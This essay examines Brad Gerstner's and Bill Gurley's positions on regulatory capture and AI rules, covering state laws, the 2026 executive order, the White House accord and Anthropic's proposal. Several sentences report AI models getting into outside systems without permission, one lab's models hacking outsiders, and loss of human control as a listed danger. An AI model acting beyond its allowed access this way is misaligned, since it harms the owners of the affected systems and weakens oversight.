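# Brad Gerstner on regulatory capture and AI safety advocacy

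## What is regulatory capture, and how did it enter the debate about AI?

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor who founded the investment firm Altimeter Capital. In *Altimeter's Brad Gerstner on Macro, Tech and Startups*, he told Elad Gil that he had started four companies and that Altimeter tends to invest a little later than the people who back founders on day one. He hosts the podcast BG2 with the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, whose best-known investment is Uber. They discussed stock-market listings and robotaxis in an early episode, *Ep7. The Great IPO Debate, Tesla Robotaxi v Uber, Tech Check*. Gurley spent four years as a Wall Street research analyst and then more than 20 as a general partner at the venture firm Benchmark, according to *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* (Ferriss, 2023).

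Gerstner opposes an approval regime for AI, under which a company could not release a model until a government body had licensed or cleared it. He has also called regulatory capture "bad in all forms", though he has said little about how it works. Gurley has discussed it at length, and his argument concerns the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them). Some of these labs have asked governments to regulate AI, and critics suspect that the labs want rules that would keep rivals out. AI safety advocates, who campaign for rules against severe harm from AI, also ask for regulation, and some of them work at the labs.

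### Stigler's theory and the mechanisms of capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, or its largest firms, gets rules written or applied for its own benefit. The theory comes from George Stigler, who won the 1982 Nobel prize in economics. Bill Gurley relies on Stigler's claim that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*).

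Stigler treated regulation as something bought and sold, whereas an older view held that governments regulate to protect the public where markets fail. Firms want government help with things they can't do themselves, such as barring a rival or propping up a price, and politicians need votes and money. The industry tends to outbid the public because each firm has much more at stake than each member of the public. For example, a hypothetical rule that costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and gives the whole sum to ten companies is worth $50 million a year to each company. Every company will hire a lobbyist for that much, but no household will hire one over $5.

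Many people use the term more narrowly, for an agency controlled by the firms it supervises. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (an airline on the main national routes). Congress ended that system in 1978, so capture need not last forever. The entrepreneur Steve Blank also reserves the term for agencies. In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (2023), he calls firms that use legislatures and courts to keep out competitors "rent seekers".

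Capture doesn't require anyone to behave corruptly. Some of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with the size of the firm. If audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for an incumbent (a firm already established in a market) with revenue of $5 billion, but half of revenue for a startup with $10 million. Blank contrasts a permit that takes an online form and $50 with a medical product that needs years of clinical trials, costing millions, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will clear it. Legislators can soften the effect with a size threshold, a level of revenue or computing power below which the rule does not apply, so that a small firm avoids the cost until it grows past the threshold.

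Limits on entry protect existing sellers more directly. If a regulator decides who may sell, each refusal or delay keeps out a competitor, and with fewer competitors, existing sellers can charge more. An approval regime for AI models would give a regulator this kind of control, although whether it kept out small firms would depend on what the regulator required and how fast it worked.

Firms obtain such rules partly by lobbying. According to the summary site tubegraph, Gurley tells of a congressman who wanted $5,000 cheques from ten to twelve people before a meeting, some of them spouses who didn't need to attend. Firms in the United States can also lobby fifty state legislatures. Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, would spare startups fifty sets of rules, but it would also mean that lobbyists had only one legislature to win over.

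Officials also move between an agency and the industry it oversees, a pattern known as the "revolving door." An official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to please it, and one who came from a company may share its views. But agencies need people who understand the industry, and most of those people have worked in it.

### Gurley's talk, "2,851 Miles"

Gurley presented these ideas to a technology audience in September 2023 at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, run by the hosts of the All-In podcast. His talk's title is the distance from Silicon Valley to Washington. Mollman describes Gurley pacing the stage and getting the crowd to shout that "regulation is the friend of the incumbent". He spent most of the talk on cases. The figures that follow are Gurley's own and come from machine-made summaries by tubegraph and Summify (*All-In Summit*).

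Gurley's first example was Tropos Networks, his fourth venture investment, which made equipment that could cover a city in wireless internet. Hundreds of mayors liked the idea of offering it free downtown. When Philadelphia made a plan to do so, Verizon got a bill through the Pennsylvania legislature to thwart it, Comcast lobbied the governor, and AT&T later joined the fight. More than 22 states eventually outlawed municipal broadband. Gurley argued that incumbents facing a cheaper product can get it banned. He has a stake in this account because he invested in the losing side, and the winners' position has some merit, since a city that gives a service away uses taxpayers' money to compete with private firms. By Blank's definitions, this is rent-seeking in a legislature and doesn't involve a captured agency.

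Gurley used the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which was supposed to promote competition and new technology, to show that a law can do the opposite of what its sponsors promised. He said that the four largest telecom companies had 48% of the market in 1996 and 85% about five years later, and that telecom equipment fell from 15% of venture investment to under 1% within ten years. But the telecom crash that began in 2000 would have driven off venture investors under any law, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from the act's.

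Gurley rated electronic health records as his strongest example of capture. The HITECH Act, part of the 2009 stimulus package, offered doctors $44,000 to adopt record-keeping software, with more money for proving "meaningful use" of it. Federal officials decided which features the software must have. Judith Faulkner, the head of the market leader Epic Systems, was a donor to President Obama and the only corporate representative on his health technology council. The Justice Department later fined Epic's smaller competitors for lacking required features. Startups usually enter a market with a simpler product that does a few things well, so Gurley called a long list of compulsory features a "brick wall". This is the talk's clearest example of how a standard can shut out newcomers without naming them. The link to Epic is weaker, because Gurley was speculating when he suggested that officials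 had modelled the list on Epic's product.

Gurley's last big example was the Covid rapid antigen test, which uses a technique dating from 1943. Germany evaluated 122 vendors and approved 96 of them, and a test there cost about 75 euro cents. In the United States, Gurley found only three vendors on a *New York Times* list, one of them Abbott, and Americans paid several times the German price. Timothy Stenzel, the FDA official who oversaw approval of the tests, had earlier spent four years at Abbott. The price gap fits equally well with Gurley's account of restricted entry and with an agency that was too cautious about accuracy, and Stenzel's old job doesn't settle which explanation is right.

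Gurley also connected a sharp fall in the number of new American banks after 2009 with the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law passed in response to the financial crisis. He cited a 1999 Morgan Stanley study which found that landmark regulation tended to raise returns for the largest companies in the regulated industry.

### From telecoms to AI

Four months before the summit, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had urged senators at a hearing to regulate AI. Gurley put the headline on the screen. "Sam's just getting started," he said, and "he wants regulation, too." Anyone who accepts Stigler's rule would suspect that a market leader asking for regulation expects to benefit from it.

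Gurley then charged more specifically that the incumbents meeting with government were "spreading a negative open-source message" because they knew open source was their biggest threat. In AI, "open source" often means an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the maker publishes so that anyone can run or alter it. Gurley's example was Meta's Llama 2. A startup can build on such a model without training its own or paying OpenAI, so a rule against open release would hurt challengers more than leaders. In the discussion after the talk, according to tubegraph, the speakers also took up Altman's idea of a new agency, modeled on the Atomic Energy Commission, to set standards for releasing AI software. They feared an industry like "big Pharma", run from Washington and closed to new firms.

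The alleged effect on competition is plausible, but the motive is harder to establish. Alongside the charge, Mollman quotes Altman's testimony that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source work, but "We still need them to comply with things." In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that very powerful models would make it easy to do great harm and that publishing them was unwise. He also admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". This helps Gurley's case, but Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own models closed. A claim that OpenAI lobbied to close other people's models for competitive reasons would need separate evidence.

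Both sides' motives are open to question. The investor Marc Andreessen warned in June 2023 of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", and Mollman notes that venture capitalists stand to gain if the startups they fund can challenge the leaders.

The charge soon spread beyond venture capital. In November 2025, after Anthropic had publicised a cyberattack carried out with AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote to a worried senator: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Fortune (2025) reports that LeCun saw the warning as a way to get legislators to restrict open-source models. Meta published the best-known of these models. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had made a similar accusation against Anthropic a month earlier. Newcomer explains the reasoning that rules would make today's large model providers government-chosen winners, and new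 models could hardly compete. A BG2 episode in October 2025 brought the older argument to the show's audience and linked to Gurley's talk. Others, including Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reject the story outright.

### Do the cases prove the rule?

If everything in the talk happened as Gurley told it, his four cases show that capture happens, and how. But he chose them because they went badly, so they can't support Stigler's "as a rule", which is a claim about frequency. To estimate how often regulation ends in capture, one would have to pick a set of regulations without knowing how they turned out, and then count the captured ones.

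Soon after the talk, a reader of the newsletter Not Boring complained in a comment that Gurley had judged all of Washington by a few egregious examples and hadn't mentioned any regulation that worked. The reader added that the economist Larry Summers had to correct Gurley on this point. Fortune (2026) makes a related point about AI, noting that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

The Morgan Stanley study comes closer to what is needed, since it looked at major laws as a group. But higher returns for the largest firms aren't the same as capture, because a law that made customers trust a product might enrich the market leader and also serve the public.

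Blank's objection is different. He agrees with Gurley that capture is real and can "strangle innovation in its crib". He also agrees about AI, and suspects that the incumbents went to Congress to lock in their lead. As a precedent, he cites AT&T, which argued in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly. The government accepted this, and AT&T kept its landline monopoly for 63 years.

Blank disagrees with Gurley about what a founder should do about regulatory capture. Gurley attributed Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington, but Blank thinks keeping that distance is poor advice for a startup in a regulated market. He thinks such a firm needs a lobbying strategy "from day one" and investors who know how agencies work. He points to Uber (where Gurley sat on the board), Airbnb, Tesla and SpaceX, which all took on entrenched rules or government-favoured rivals and won.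 These examples show that an incumbent's hold over a regulator can be broken. But they too are hand-picked, and all four companies became rich enough to fight, so they provide little evidence about the startups that ran out of money first.

Gurley's proposals in 2023 were modest and would not abolish regulation. He wanted "massive transparency" about political money, with every donation made public as soon as it is received, and he called the revolving door a massive problem.

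### Gurley on Anthropic in 2026

By 2026 Gurley had turned his attention from OpenAI to Anthropic. On the All-In podcast he called the company "a mystery to me", saying he had never seen a firm lead its field and also speak so badly of what it made. NDTV reports that he at first attributed this to optics and regulatory capture. He then spent about 30 days studying Anthropic's public material, which according to Benzinga included the writings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and developed what he calls the "Dr. Frankenstein theory".

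Gurley's theory is that some people at Anthropic are excited about "building a species that's superior to humans". Business Insider's *VC Bill Gurley Says Anthropic Is Trying to Build an AI God* (2026) reported his remarks in June. "I think they're midwifing a deity here," he said, calling this "more scary to me" than regulatory capture. Part of his evidence was a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" about an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to humans. Amodei listed that as one of several possibilities, so it is weak evidence of what the company intends. Anthropic has not said that it plans any such thing, and it declined to comment.

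Gurley's two theories are in tension. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they are creating something superhuman, they have a reason to want regulation that is unrelated to shutting out competitors. Sacks, on the same podcast, gave only the commercial explanation, that a firm can extend its "monopolistic control over this industry" by branding itself as the safe one and its rivals as reckless. Amodei says he wants regulation because he is "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies policing themselves. As proof of sincerity, he cites Anthropic's decision, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to hold back its chatbot Claude, which he thinks probably lost it the lead in the consumer market. That decision is some evidence of motive, but it doesn't show who would gain from the rules, since a company can profit from regulation it sincerely supports.

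Gurley returned to regulatory capture in September 2026, just after Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and outside evaluators inside the labs. According to Eastmoney's *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026), Gurley replied on X that he dislikes regulation because it is hard to design and very easy to capture, but that people who insist on it should at least try to design it properly. He had been studying the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and said investigators had found regulatory capture at the core of both. Boeing, he said, had grown too close to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the power company Tepco to Japan's nuclear safety agency. He concluded that if safety is the first aim, the regulator must have power over the companies and be accountable for the result, and that a friendly third party with many ties to them would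 be flawed from the start.

Some writers who want AI regulated share that distrust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to set the rules.

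The failures at Boeing and Fukushima differ from those in "2,851 Miles". In 2023 Gurley was mostly describing rules that kept newcomers out, and the natural remedy was fewer rules. At Boeing and Tepco, regulators were too soft on incumbents, so Gurley argues for stronger regulators. These remedies can conflict, because an agency with real power over the frontier labs might also take longer to approve a startup's product than the startup can survive.

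## What rules for AI does Gerstner accept, and which does he reject?

Gerstner accepts a short government review of powerful new models, and he says companies are responsible for what they sell. He rejects an approval regime, and he has objected to each of the fifty states writing its own AI law. He has said most of this in podcasts and interviews, a few sentences at a time, while the Trump administration was still working out its policy.

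### State laws and federal preemption

The BG2 episode of 14 October 2025, Gurley's last as regular co-host, covered state AI laws. Gurley was leaving to work on a book and on policy questions, including regulatory capture. Gerstner said of Gurley's views, "I'll bring those opinions to bear for our audience."

The episode dealt with two laws. Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 but not yet in force, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. California's SB 243, which the governor had signed the day before, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

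BG2Pod's *AI Bubble, Stablecoin Boom, and Runnin' Down a Dream* (2025), a transcript with a machine-made summary, gives the case against state AI laws. According to the summary, American companies would have to follow fifty sets of rules while their foreign competitors followed one, so federal preemption was urgent, partly to prevent capture by incumbents. The summary doesn't specify which host argued what, and it credits Gerstner with a line about "jumping on board the crypto train" that the episode's chapter list credits to Gurley. Gurley had also made the point about incumbents for years, so attributing the whole argument to Gerstner would be a mistake.

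One weakness in the argument, whoever made it, is that a state law binds anyone who serves people in that state, so a Chinese company with a chatbot in California also has to obey SB 243. State laws affect American firms more only because the United States is their main market.

On BG2 of 31 October, Gerstner raised state AI laws with Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Altman said he didn't know how OpenAI was supposed to comply with the Colorado act. Nadella thought Microsoft and OpenAI would cope with a patchwork of state laws, but startups would struggle. This is the fixed-cost argument again, and coming from Microsoft's chief executive, it's a little awkward for the theory that incumbents always want more rules. If fifty sets of rules protect Microsoft from startups, Nadella was arguing against Microsoft's interest. But Microsoft might save more from having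 one law than it would lose to the extra competition.

A week later Gerstner was a guest on All-In (2025), in an episode that discussed "the need for a federal framework on AI" and Jensen Huang's remark that China would win the AI race. The chapter list doesn't name the speaker who wanted the framework. The White House has since proposed one that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. As of July 2026 it was only a proposal. Preemption on those terms would remove the state rules without putting a federal regulator in their place.

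### The "FDA for AI" dispute

The argument over approval began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in software all over the world. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. The White House started planning a directive on AI and cybersecurity. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, raised the possibility of reviewing AI models somewhat like the FDA reviews drugs.

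The comparison alarmed investors because a drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has convinced the FDA, with trial results, that the medicine is safe and effective. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application. AI companies release new versions of their models every few months, so a model could be out of date before a review of that length was finished.

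Gerstner said on All-In that an approval regime would be a "disaster". He gave several reasons, and they aren't equally good.

One objection was that Washington would be picking winners. An agency that decides which models may go on sale also decides which companies earn money from them, and officials could use that power to help friends or hurt enemies. This is a reasonable fear about any administration, but officials can already do some of this. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model without an approval regime. A licensing agency would make such interventions routine, although it would probably also come with written criteria and a right of appeal.

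Gerstner also thought approval would put the American lead over China at risk. The risk depends largely on how long each review takes. A lab can keep training its next model while it waits to sell the finished one. If an American lab is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, it loses a month of sales during a one-month review but keeps roughly the same research lead. A review with no time limit is much worse, because the lab loses the revenue that pays for the next model.

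His remaining complaint was the added burden on companies. A size threshold would spare most startups. Gerstner would be right about the burden if the agency reviewed every model, including small ones that a startup had adapted from an open-weight release.

Gerstner did accept a weaker kind of oversight. He was content for labs to show their models to the government, and he wanted the government to have more capacity to check them for cyber risks, with a time limit on the checks. The important difference from an FDA is that a company can go ahead if it has heard nothing by the deadline.

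Suppose that on the 29th day reviewers find that a model can break into hospital networks. If they can block the release, the scheme is an approval regime with a deadline; otherwise, they can only warn the company. Gerstner doesn't appear to have said which he would choose, and his disagreement with the people who want mandatory testing, including Amodei, depends largely on the answer.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

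President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, with technology executives in the Oval Office. He cancelled because he disliked the text and didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. On 2 June he signed a version without a ceremony. O'Brien reports that it lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, less than some in the industry had expected. Companies choose whether to take part. The White House also rejected the FDA comparison almost outright, saying "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

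The order came close to what Gerstner had said he could accept. He doesn't appear to have commented on the final text, and nothing suggests that he shaped it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, all welcomed it, though Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled in its first year.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" and liked that it was voluntary. But the director of the National Security Agency would lead in deciding which models deserved scrutiny, and the government would choose which "trusted partners" got early access to them. Londoño thought officials could "weaponize" this discretion against a company they were fighting with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Gerstner has the same worry about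 the government picking winners, but here it applies to the kind of light review he accepts.

The details that followed didn't remove the problem. Goryachev (2026) says in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a consultant's blog post, that officials went over the testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August. The threshold that determines which models it covers is classified. A company with security clearances and a Washington office can probably find out what the threshold is, while a startup may have to guess. Secrecy may be justified, since a public threshold might reveal what the government fears most. But Gurley's audience in 2023 would have recognised an arrangement in which four large companies discuss a secret standard with officials.

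### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

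The accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
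3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The measures could eventually become law under the text, but for now it creates no legal duty, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*, reports that Altman thought it "much better than nothing" and expected more to be needed. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) describes investors and founders at San Francisco's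 Tech Week as delighted with the White House's hands-off approach.

Gerstner attended the signing and defended the accord in interviews, which CEOInterviews.AI has collected on its page *Brad Gerstner*. "We have dual objectives here, fast and safe," he said. He wanted the most resilient "regulatory and self-regulatory framework" possible "without smothering the industry". He told companies, "You're responsible for the products that you create," and pointed to existing liability, product and national security laws, which the Justice Department and the FBI can enforce. Of people in Washington who wanted more, he said, "There will never be enough regulation." He had an interest in the outcome. On BG2 a year earlier, he had described himself as a shareholder in Nvidia, one of the six signatories.

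Liability law fits Gerstner's wider argument well because firms don't have to wait for an official's permission to enter the market, and a firm that harms nobody should owe nothing. It's also the part of his case that depends least on trusting the companies, because an injured customer can sue whether or not the board committee did its job.

But liability applies after the harm is done, and it does little to discourage the very largest risks. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If a company of that size caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most about a fifth of it, and its shareholders would lose no more than if it had caused $1 trillion. Anthropic itself warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, as Basu notes. Proving who caused the harm can also be difficult, especially if a criminal has altered an open-weight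 model, and courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Congress could address some of this by requiring insurance or clarifying the law, but that would take new legislation, and Gerstner was defending existing laws.

Self-regulation had a poor record in the months before the signing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures. But on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. That report, if accurate, is more damaging, because it means managers ignored a danger their staff had noticed. The accord's board committee is meant to catch this kind of failure, but no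 official can punish a company whose committee ignores it.

According to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the accord at a White House state dinner the week before. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) names Zuckerberg and Huang as executives who had played down fears of runaway AI. So an incumbent helped to design the rules for incumbents, and the six signatories will now meet to write the standards. The accord is voluntary, so it can't shut anyone out of a market, but if Congress later turned those standards into law, new companies would have to meet requirements that their largest competitors had drafted. Someone who thinks regulatory capture is bad in all forms ought to worry about this, but Gerstner doesn't appear to have discussed it. Gurley's warning that month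 about friendly third parties also applies to the accord's outside auditors if the labs choose and pay them.

### Do other industries show that safety rules are harmless?

Kahn (2026) published the best-known reply to the case against regulation, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* six weeks before the accord. Kahn was answering Sacks and doesn't mention Gerstner. Sacks had warned that an AI agency would resemble the Department of Motor Vehicles, the American office known for its queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, which "will not adopt the same constraints", caught up. Gerstner's objections are similar enough that Kahn's reply is relevant to them too.

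Kahn starts with restaurants, borrowing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn adds that this has become less true since California passed its law on frontier AI. Health rules probably reduce the number of restaurants somewhat, and big chains find them easier to follow. Even so, San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks diners are plainly better off with food safety rules. He makes the same point about cars, arguing that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that regulation isn't the main reason the industry is concentrated.

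This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all regulation ends in monopoly, but a weaker one to Gerstner, who objects to one type of regulation. Restaurant inspectors look for known hazards, such as warm fridges and mice, and don't have to approve each new dish. Nobody has an equally settled list of what makes a frontier model dangerous, so a regulator might demand more and more tests, or might run the wrong ones and pass a dangerous model. Kahn's list also includes product liability, which Gerstner already accepts.

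On China, Kahn replies that Beijing already has stricter laws than Washington on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. Those laws wouldn't slow anyone's research much. A better example would have been China's requirement, since 2023, that many public chatbots pass a security assessment and register with its internet regulator, mostly so that the government can control their political content. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models anyway, so a check before release doesn't seem to be fatal to an AI industry. The check may still have held them back, since nobody knows how they would have done without it.

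Kahn also observes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material. Gerstner's side could reply that American utilities ordered almost no new nuclear reactors for about three decades after 1978. High costs and the accident at Three Mile Island contributed a lot to that, so the example doesn't prove that regulators were to blame, but it does show that an industry can stall under heavy safety rules.

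Kahn could have made more use of the example of cars. The American government sets compulsory safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them, and officials can test cars afterwards and order recalls. New models don't need government approval before they go on sale. A similar law for AI could make the accord's audits compulsory and punish companies that lied about them, without making anyone wait for a licence. Gerstner's arguments about queues and picking winners would be weak objections to such a law, though the largest companies could still lobby over what the standards said.

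## Does Gerstner think the leading labs want rules that shut out rivals?

Gerstner doesn't appear to have accused any named lab of wanting rules that shut out rivals. He agrees with David Sacks that regulatory capture is bad, but when Sacks accused Anthropic of it, Gerstner defended the company. He has a lot of money invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The exchanges with Sacks

On All-In in early May 2026, Sacks compared Anthropic to John D. Rockefeller selling "Safe Oil" and called safety policies a form of regulatory capture. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by 1880. The comparison fits Sacks's charge that Anthropic brands itself as the safe choice.

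The comparison doesn't fit the history very well. Standard Oil got its position mostly by getting secret railway discounts and buying up competitors, and safety rules had little to do with it. Badly refined kerosene was also a real hazard, because it made lamps explode.

Gerstner called the monopoly charge "ridiculous" and pointed to the competition between labs. That is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic has a monopoly now, because OpenAI and Google sell rival models and customers can switch, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture. Stigler's theory is about whole industries, and a few firms that compete fiercely can all gain from a rule that keeps out new rivals. American airlines, for example, competed for passengers while the Civil Aeronautics Board kept newcomers out.

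In an exchange on X in July, Gerstner agreed with Sacks that open source must thrive and that regulatory capture is bad. He added that the frontier labs would thrive anyway. He didn't say that any of them was seeking capture. The exchange followed remarks by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

If Gerstner is right that the labs will do well alongside strong open-weight models, they have less to gain from rules against those models. But a prosperous firm may still want to get rid of a cheaper competitor. Verizon, for example, was doing well when it fought Philadelphia's free wireless plan.

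Gerstner can consistently condemn regulatory capture and defend Anthropic as long as Anthropic isn't seeking capture, but he doesn't seem to have explained how he would tell whether it is. His position is also a little unusual because he defends the company against Sacks but rejects an approval regime, and Anthropic's chief executive wants something close to one.

### What Altimeter owns

Altimeter took part in OpenAI's 2024 funding round. GeekWire's *OpenAI investor says the next step for the ChatGPT maker should be* reports that an audience member asked Gerstner about AI safeguards around that time. He began by saying that publicly traded companies have to be more transparent and accountable, and that he hoped OpenAI would go public next. A listing forces a company to disclose its risks, but mainly for the benefit of people who might buy the shares. It also gives early investors a way to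 sell.

Gerstner's financial interest in the leading labs grew in 2026. In March, OpenAI (2026) listed Altimeter among the investors in a $122 billion round that valued the company at $852 billion. On 28 May, about three weeks after the "Safe Oil" exchange, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion and named Altimeter first among the four lead investors. Gerstner said in the announcement that Anthropic was ready to "lead the next phase of AI innovation". Rounds of that size take time to arrange, so he may well have been negotiating the investment when he defended the company. Jason Calacanis, one of the hosts of All-In, jibed that Gerstner was defending his investments.

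In November Gerstner told CNBC that Altimeter aimed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), five times more than in any previous IPO, as International Business Times' *Altimeter Plans $5 Billion Anthropic IPO Investment* (2026) reported. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Altimeter got all the shares it asked for, it bought about 6% of the offering.

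In the same interview, Gerstner said of Anthropic and OpenAI, "We're major shareholders in both." Lange (2026), in *Brad Gerstner Says AI Is at Its 'Google 2005' Moment*, quotes him comparing AI with internet search, where some 20 companies gave way to one that took "99% of all the upside". He expected Anthropic and OpenAI to "capture the lion's share of the economic value".

That forecast is hard to reconcile with his reply to Sacks in May, because a person who expects two companies to take most of the money can't rely much on competition between labs to keep the market open. The two are still strictly compatible, since two firms aren't a monopoly and they could win by making better products. The forecast may also be wrong. Lange notes that Google's cloud revenue had risen 103% to $31 billion and that its Gemini models had reached a billion users.

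Altimeter also has large investments outside the two labs. Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings* (2026) reproduces the firm's regulatory filing for 30 September, which lists 17 positions worth $10.3 billion. Nvidia made up 22.2% of the total and Meta 11.9%. An earlier filing, on Equibles' *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*, includes Amazon, Microsoft, the chipmaker Cerebras and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's lab xAI. These filings exclude shares in private companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in them.

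Gerstner has since said he cut Nvidia from a large position to a small one during 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Brad Gerstner trims NVIDIA and bets $5 billion on Anthropic's IPO* (2026). But Nvidia was still Altimeter's largest listed holding at the end of September. Either he sold most of the stake in the following six weeks, or he was comparing its size with all of Altimeter's holdings, including private ones.

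Calacanis's jibe would explain why Gerstner defends Anthropic, but not why he opposes an approval regime. If Sacks were right that strict rules would hand the market to Anthropic, a major shareholder ought to welcome them, but Gerstner called them a disaster. He may think that delays would cost the labs more than reduced competition would earn them, in which case his argument also serves his financial interest. He may also simply believe what he says, and his holdings alone can't show whether he does.

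### Anthropic's June proposal

The best test of Sacks's charge is what Anthropic has asked for. Until 2026 it mostly asked for transparency laws requiring labs to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He thinks Claude Mythos's ability to find security flaws changed that.

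In this essay, published in June 2026, Amodei proposes regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test each of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

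The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is more tentative about blocking. It offers legislators several options and suggests they could start with a lighter version. In the main option, an agency would look for specific violations, such as a missing risk report, an evaluator with too little access, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the company or bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which might have to go to court for each penalty and would have to treat all developers alike.

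This is quite different from drug approval. Gerstner's complaint about picking winners still partly applies, but an agency that must prove a listed violation to a judge has less room for favouritism than one that grants licences as it sees fit.

Anthropic also addresses Gurley's worry that evaluators would be too friendly with the labs. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. An agency could rate them and assign the best ones to companies at random, and a common fund could pay them. These protections are sensible, although several are only suggestions. A licence for evaluators would itself be a barrier to entry, and the large labs would have a strong interest in who got one.

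OpenAI had published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release, and most of what the proposal would need to work doesn't exist yet. So the two leading labs disagreed about blocking releases, the power that matters most to Gerstner.

### Amodei's reply in August, and Hoffman's defence

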